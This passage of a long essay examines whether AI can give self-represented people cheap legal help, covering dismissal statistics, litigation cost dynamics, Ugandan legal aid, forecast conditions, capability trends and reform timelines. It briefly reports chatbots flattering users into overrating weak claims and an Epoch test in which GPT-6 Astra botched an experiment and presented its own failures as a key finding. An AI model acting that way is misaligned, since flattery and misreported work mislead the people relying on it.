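One group had only three wins, so the difference in wins is too small to mean anything. The difference in dismissals is statistically significant, and Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations. A federal complaint has to state enough facts to make the claim plausible, and chatbots are better at adding citations than at drawing those facts out of the user. AI may also make it so easy to sue that people file weaker cases. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Graciela Dela Torre, so a person with a poor claim may think it is a good one.

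Part of the gap may also disappear once slower cases finish. AI-like writing became more common every year, so the flagged complaints are newer on average. Recent lawsuits that have already ended are disproportionately ones that ended quickly, often by dismissal. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases could distort the results.

Shah and Levy avoid this problem by giving every case the same 180 days to finish. They found little change in how self-represented cases ended. Dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% of the cases that finished in that time, and settlements from 20% to 23%. Losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law sees this as a modest improvement. It may be, but the figures do not show what the settlements were worth, and they include self-represented people who did not use AI.

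Neither study can show what would have happened to the same people without AI. Some of them would never have sued. Suppose 100 people a year file a certain kind of claim and five win. If AI doubles the number of claims and the success rate stays the same, five more people win, but the number who lose rises from 95 to 190, and many of them will have paid the $405 federal filing fee. Cohen-Sasson points out that some people value being heard even if they lose.

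Neither study has data on the outcomes of eviction or debt cases in state courts. JUSTICE's figures describe how people use AI, and Carr was reporting judges' opinions of documents, so neither is evidence that using a chatbot makes a tenant more likely to keep her home.

A randomised trial could provide that evidence by offering an AI tool to some tenants and the usual leaflets to others, then checking who had kept their homes a year later. If half of tenants normally keep their homes and the tool raised this to 55%, the trial would need about 3,100 tenants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have trouble stopping the comparison group from using ChatGPT.

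*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that there appears to be no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-written legal documents. Yet a New York judge who adopts the state's model rule on AI can require them to review and certify such documents just as lawyers do. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that AI's high test scores may make things worse by giving people too much confidence, since the tests measure legal reasoning and people without lawyers also struggle with procedure.

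### Why cheaper legal work may not mean cheaper results

Better AI might fix many of these faults, but *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that even very advanced AI will not, by default, help people get the legal results they want at lower cost. The paper gives three reasons, which are that unauthorized practice rules may keep useful tools from the public, opponents will also use AI, and people will still have to read and decide things.

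Their argument about opponents depends on a distinction between the work lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, and what clients want, such as winning or settling. AI clearly makes the work cheaper. But a lawsuit is a contest, so the result often depends on how good one side's work is compared with the other's.

Suppose, as a crude simplification, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work in the case. Two companies each pay for 20 hours, so each has a 50% chance. Then AI doubles what a lawyer can do in an hour. Each company could now pay for 10 hours and still have a 50% chance. But if only one cuts back, its chance falls to a third, because its opponent is doing twice as much work. So both keep paying for 20 hours. The cost and the odds are the same as before, and the judge has twice as much to read.

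Curl and colleagues think something similar happened when documents became digital. Computers made it much easier to search the records that the two sides in a lawsuit exchange during discovery, but they also created far more records to search, and lawyers could use large requests to run up an opponent's costs. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. The increase is suggestive at best, since many other things could have raised costs in those years, and Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on discovery is limited.

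Judges' time is the other constraint. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and it has added few since 1990. Yonathan Arbel, a legal scholar whom Curl and colleagues cite, roughly estimates that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Courts could respond by taking longer or handing more work to assistants. They could also make it harder to sue, which would most hurt the people AI was supposed to help.

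Federal figures show more work for the courts but no delays so far. By the spring of 2025, a case with a self-represented party generated 23.3 entries in the court's record in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. In cases where both sides had lawyers, the number rose from 18.2 to 22.5. There were also more self-represented cases, so their total entries per court rose by 158%. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were still finishing about as quickly as before the pandemic. Judges may be spending less time on each document, or the delays may still be to come.

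Curl and colleagues accept that AI could make some legal help cheaper. Estate planning has no opposing party, so cheaper drafting can simply mean a cheaper will. AI might also cut the cost of human lawyers by doing their office work. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 Clio study in which lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an average eight-hour day and spent part of the rest finding clients, doing administrative work and chasing bills.

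### When one side starts with nothing

The argument works best for two companies that can both afford lawyers, and is much weaker when one side has no help. Suppose the landlord's lawyer does nine units of work on an eviction and the tenant does one, which gives her a 10% chance of winning under the same crude assumption. If AI doubles the lawyer's output to 18 but lets the tenant produce six, her chance rises to 25%. She gains even though her opponent also has AI, because she started with so little. In reality, no amount of work will help a tenant who has no defence.

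Debt cases are the clearest example, because most defendants never respond, so there is no contest to escalate. Curl and colleagues agree that helping defendants respond would be valuable. A defendant who files even a short answer may force the company suing her to prove that she owes the money, and the company may have bought the debt with poor records.

But creditors can also use AI to bring more cases, as Garfield's customers already do in England. If a court receives 1,000 debt claims and 6% of defendants respond, as in Los Angeles, 60 people defend themselves and 940 do not respond. If AI doubles both the number of claims and the response rate, those figures rise to 240 and 1,760. Whether AI helps debtors overall will depend heavily on whether it reaches people who currently ignore the court's letters, and the federal figures show no sign that it is bringing more defendants forward.

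### BarefootLaw in Uganda

How AI compares with a human lawyer matters least in places with hardly any lawyers. Uganda has far fewer lawyers per person than the US or England, and most of them work in and around the capital, Kampala. Gerald Abila runs BarefootLaw, a Ugandan organisation that tries to bring legal help to remote communities across the country. *A Bridge or Substitute for Justice* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, features BarefootLaw in an article on AI and access to justice.

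A good answer would help a Ugandan farmer with a land dispute more than it would help the tenant in California, because the farmer is several hours from the nearest lawyer and the tenant can at least try a legal aid office. A bad answer may also do the farmer more harm, because she may have only her family and local leaders to check it with, while most of the British chatbot users had somewhere else to check what they were told. Chatbots were probably also trained on less Ugandan law, because much less of it is online.

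This makes a service like BarefootLaw a harder test of Khosla's promise than another chatbot for Americans. To find out whether such a service works, somebody would have to check a year later whether the farmer still has her land, because the number of people who contact the service would show only that they want help.

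## What a realistic timeline has to include

Vinod Khosla set 2033 as the date for free AI lawyers but never explained what would count as meeting it. A chatbot that explains a lease might be enough, and people can already use one. The prediction might instead require an AI service that defends a tenant against eviction and pays for its own mistakes, which nobody sells.

### A forecast someone could check

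A forecast can be tested only if it names the service, who will get it, where, by when, and what work humans will still do. For the tenant with the three-day notice, the forecast might be that by 31 December 2033, any tenant in California with an income below 125% of the federal poverty level can get free software that works out her deadline, chooses her defences and drafts her answer. No lawyer would check the draft, and the company would compensate her if its mistake cost her the case.

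In January 2034 a researcher could test this by giving the service 200 real eviction notices, having housing lawyers grade the drafts, and reading the company's contract.

Changing one detail of the forecast can move its date by years. Without the promise of compensation, much of the forecast is already true. Free chatbots will draft an answer, although some drafts will leave out a good defence. If a lawyer checks every draft, a legal aid office could offer the service fairly soon, but only to as many tenants as its lawyers have time for.

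Forecasters also have to define "everyone" in advance as either the people who could use the service or those who do. Otherwise, if every tenant in California could use it but only one in ten had heard of it, Khosla and a legal aid lawyer could disagree about whether his prediction had come true.

### Six conditions and the last to be met

A service like this depends on six conditions:

1. Ability: the software gets the matter right when an ordinary person uses it, which includes asking about facts she did not mention.
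2. Legal permission: a law, court rule or licence allows a company to offer the service.
3. Liability and insurance: somebody accepts responsibility for mistakes and can afford to pay for them.
4. Confidentiality: the other side cannot read what the user typed.
5. Acceptance by courts: a judge will accept the documents and hear whoever presents them.
6. Access: people with little money, weak English or little confidence with computers can use it.

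The service arrives when the last condition is met. Suppose, for illustration, that ability arrives in 2027, permission in 2030 and insurance in 2031, and that the other three conditions are met by then. The service would arrive in 2031, even if ability came a year earlier. If lawyers' objections delayed permission until 2033, the service would be delayed until 2033 too.

The conditions affect one another. An insurer wants a record of past claims before it sets a price, and a company cannot build that record until it is allowed to sell the service. If insurers wait two years after that, a service permitted in 2030 would be insured in 2032. A regulator will also more readily approve an eviction tool that has outperformed housing lawyers in a test, so faster progress in AI could bring the date forward even if the software's ability is not the last condition to be met.

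A forecaster can also be fairly confident that each condition will be met and still be wrong to expect the service. If each of the six has an 80% chance of being met by 2033, and they are independent, the chance that all six are met is 0.8^6, or about 26%. If they are always met or missed together, the chance is 80%. The true figure is probably between the two.

Access may be the condition that technology executives discuss least, but Khosla has not ignored it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reads Khosla's 2024 essay as treating fair distribution as a separate problem that abundance would not necessarily solve. Khosla proposes a universal basic income as the remedy, which would help a tenant pay her rent but not understand a court form.

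### Five services compared

The table applies the conditions to an American who uses AI without a lawyer, as of early December 2026. The last row is a judgement about which condition will probably take longest to meet.

| Condition | Reading a lease | Small debt claim | Visa application | Contested custody | Criminal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Good on general law | Good on simple claims | Poor on recent rules | Little tested on disputed facts | Little tested on disputed facts |
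| Permission | Unsettled | Unsettled | Federal limits on who may represent people | Outside Colorado's policy if a parent could lose custody | Outside Colorado's policy if an adult could go to prison |
| Liability and insurance | Missing, but losses are often small | Missing, but the debt limits the loss | Missing, and money may not repair the harm | Missing, and money cannot repair the harm | Missing, and money cannot repair the harm |
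| Confidentiality | Seldom matters | Probably protected once a lawsuit is likely | Matters, since the government decides | Matters a great deal | Essential, and one defendant has already lost it |
| Courts | Not involved | User can speak for herself | An agency usually decides first | User can speak for herself, with difficulty | Judge must agree to let the defendant go without a lawyer |
| Access | Free chatbots | Free chatbots, plus a court fee | Language is often a barrier | User must gather and present evidence | Poor defendants facing prison get a free lawyer |
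| Probably last | Liability | Liability | Permission | Ability or permission | Permission, possibly never |

Reading a lease requires the fewest conditions to be met, so an AI lawyer that can do this arguably already exists. Reid Hoffman also used this example in his prediction. A renter who misunderstands a pet clause may lose part of a deposit, and many people would accept that risk for a free answer.

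Small debt claims show how much location matters. An English business can use Garfield, a licensed firm. An American business with the same unpaid invoice can ask a chatbot to draft the claim, but has no comparable firm to sue if the draft is wrong.

Much of a visa application is forms, but it is harder than it looks because models are weak on recent immigration rules and an applicant may not know the rules have changed. LawFairy's fixed rules avoid part of this problem.

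In a custody dispute, the parents often disagree about what happened, and the judge has to decide which of them to believe. The software would have to help a parent choose witnesses and prepare for hostile questions, even though the parent's account might be inaccurate. Financial compensation from the company could not make up for a bad result.

Criminal defence is different because the US Constitution already entitles a poor defendant facing prison to a lawyer at public expense. It is therefore fairer to compare an AI lawyer with a public defender, who may be very overworked, than with no help at all. AI will probably reach these defendants first through the defender's office, where it could search hours of police video while the lawyer remains responsible for the case.

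### How fast ability is improving

Of the six conditions, ability has by far the most data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

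At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. A 27-hour horizon would reach roughly 270 hours by November 2027. That is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, much more than most lawyers could spend on an eviction. But the tenant needs software that succeeds far more than half the time, and most of METR's tasks are not legal work.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. At METR's pace, a factor of 2.3 is only a little over four months of progress.

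Forecasts for the next year are much bolder. In November, the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, it could do everything a lawyer does at a desk, and Mustafa Suleyman's prediction about lawyers' tasks would be right or only a few months early.

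Their biggest reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer was less than 4% under even the project's most aggressive model. They were right to update on such a surprise, but their forecast could move back because it moved this far on one company's partly secret data.

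The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although Lifland and colleagues want the industry to slow down. If governments and companies took their advice, AI would develop the predicted abilities later.

### Tests on real work

AI progress is less impressive on work that a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics because software can check each answer immediately. It may take months to find out whether a tenant should have accepted a settlement, and sometimes nobody ever finds out.

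The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A legal AI could make a similar mistake by searching badly for cases and then telling a tenant that no court has accepted her defence.

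In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. This report came out three weeks after the first, and if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model eliminated almost half of the remaining failures. Epoch had already dropped one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

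A model at 82% may be ready for a law firm, which can correct the rest, well before it is ready for the tenant.

Ramez Naam thinks the best-known forecasts are badly wrong about real work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's published data on their internal research tasks with METR-style horizons that he estimated from models' benchmark scores. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates the best model's horizon in September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

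A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If real work improved as fast as the benchmarks, Naam's data would delay the optimists' dates by only that long. His more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks between June and October, so the gap has been widening. Critics replied that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Four months is also a short time to judge a trend.

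This evidence suggests that an AI lawyer could handle work with clear rules fairly soon, but the timing for strategy is late or very uncertain. Epoch's Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job to AI and saw it fail at every task, but he still expected it to succeed at some of them by 2030.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence would remove these limits. An AI that outperformed every lawyer could draft a new licensing rule in seconds, but a state supreme court would still have to consult people and vote on it.

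They criticise bans on AI legal advice, along with resistance to self-driving cars, as examples of protecting the status quo at the cost of progress. In their view, people who find a bottleneck should then ask how to widen it. For the tenant, that might mean requiring companies to publish accuracy tests on eviction cases, which would help regulators and insurers judge the software.

Optimists can point out that many Americans and Britons already ask chatbots about their legal problems, although no regulator has approved a chatbot for this purpose. Widespread use may also make a ban politically difficult, since legislators would be taking away something that millions of voters use.

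This is a good reply for answers and drafts. When those became available did not depend on permission, and Kapoor and colleagues' argument explains little about why a tenant can or cannot get them. But using a chatbot without permission does not make anybody answerable for its mistakes. The optimists' argument is weakest for the people with the most to lose, because they need an adviser who will take responsibility.

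### How long legal reform takes

Past reforms give a rough idea of how long permission might take, though their timelines varied widely. England and Wales took more than eight years to open law firms to outside owners through "alternative business structures". The government asked Sir David Clementi to review legal services in July 2003, Parliament passed the Legal Services Act in October 2007, and the first alternative business structure received its licence in October 2011.

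Arizona took a little over two years to loosen its rules on which businesses may provide legal services. Its supreme court set up a task force in late 2018, approved the change in August 2020 and licensed the first firms in early 2021. The court could move faster than England because it makes the rules for lawyers itself, whereas England needed an Act of Parliament and a new oversight body. As Curl and colleagues point out, restrictions on which businesses may provide legal services can also keep AI from consumers.

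Texas acted even faster. Its legislature exempted legal software within five months of the January 1999 ruling against Parsons Technology, probably because the amendment was short and an existing product was at risk.

If California began a similar reform in January 2027, it would finish in mid-2027 at Texas's speed, in spring 2029 at Arizona's and in 2035 at England's. Khosla's date of 2033 is well within that range for one state. A free lawyer for every American would require a similar change in nearly every state, and some reforms, like Texas's shelved plan for trained non-lawyers, may never take effect.

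Litigation offers no reliable shortcut. Upsolve sued New York in January 2022 and is still waiting for a final answer almost five years later.

Regulators can act faster by adopting a non-prosecution policy than by changing the rules. Bednarz and colleagues recommend such policies as a "practical, near-term" step, and Colorado's experience supports that recommendation. The state's Access to Justice Commission had asked the supreme court to consider revising its rules for new technology, according to NCSC's *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology*. The ABA Journal reported that a subcommittee of the court's advisory committee then developed the non-prosecution policy, so companies got a temporary promise before any permanent rule.

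Several legal steps already have dates:

| Date | Step | Condition it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | EU product liability directive covers products sold after this date | Liability, but not for purely financial loss |
| End of 2026 | New York's legislative session ends, and the chatbot bill probably lapses | Permission and liability |
| 2027 | Utah's sandbox pilot ends | Permission |
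| September 2028 | Colorado's non-prosecution pilot ends unless the regulator renews it | Permission |
| December 2028 or later | Federal rule on machine-generated evidence could take effect | Acceptance by courts |

The last date is an estimate because the proposal is still under study. Federal evidence rules normally take effect on 1 December, after several committees and the Supreme Court have approved them.

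None of these steps would give the tenant an insured AI lawyer. Utah's could come closest to allowing her to use an AI lawyer, if she lived there and the state adopted the exemption its working group proposed. Nothing scheduled would make American companies insure their legal answers, so liability could easily be the last condition to be met, even in states that reform quickly.

Colorado's pilot ends in September 2028. If a permanent rule took as long as Arizona's reform, the state would have had to start work by about the middle of 2026 to avoid a gap. By then it had at least begun to consider AI more broadly. Colorado Lawyer's *The Legal Technology Advisory Committee* (2026) describes the supreme court's newest committee, which in August was still developing guidelines on generative AI for courts, lawyers and the public. A company deciding now whether to build an eviction tool for Colorado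 has to guess whether a permanent rule will be ready before the pilot ends.
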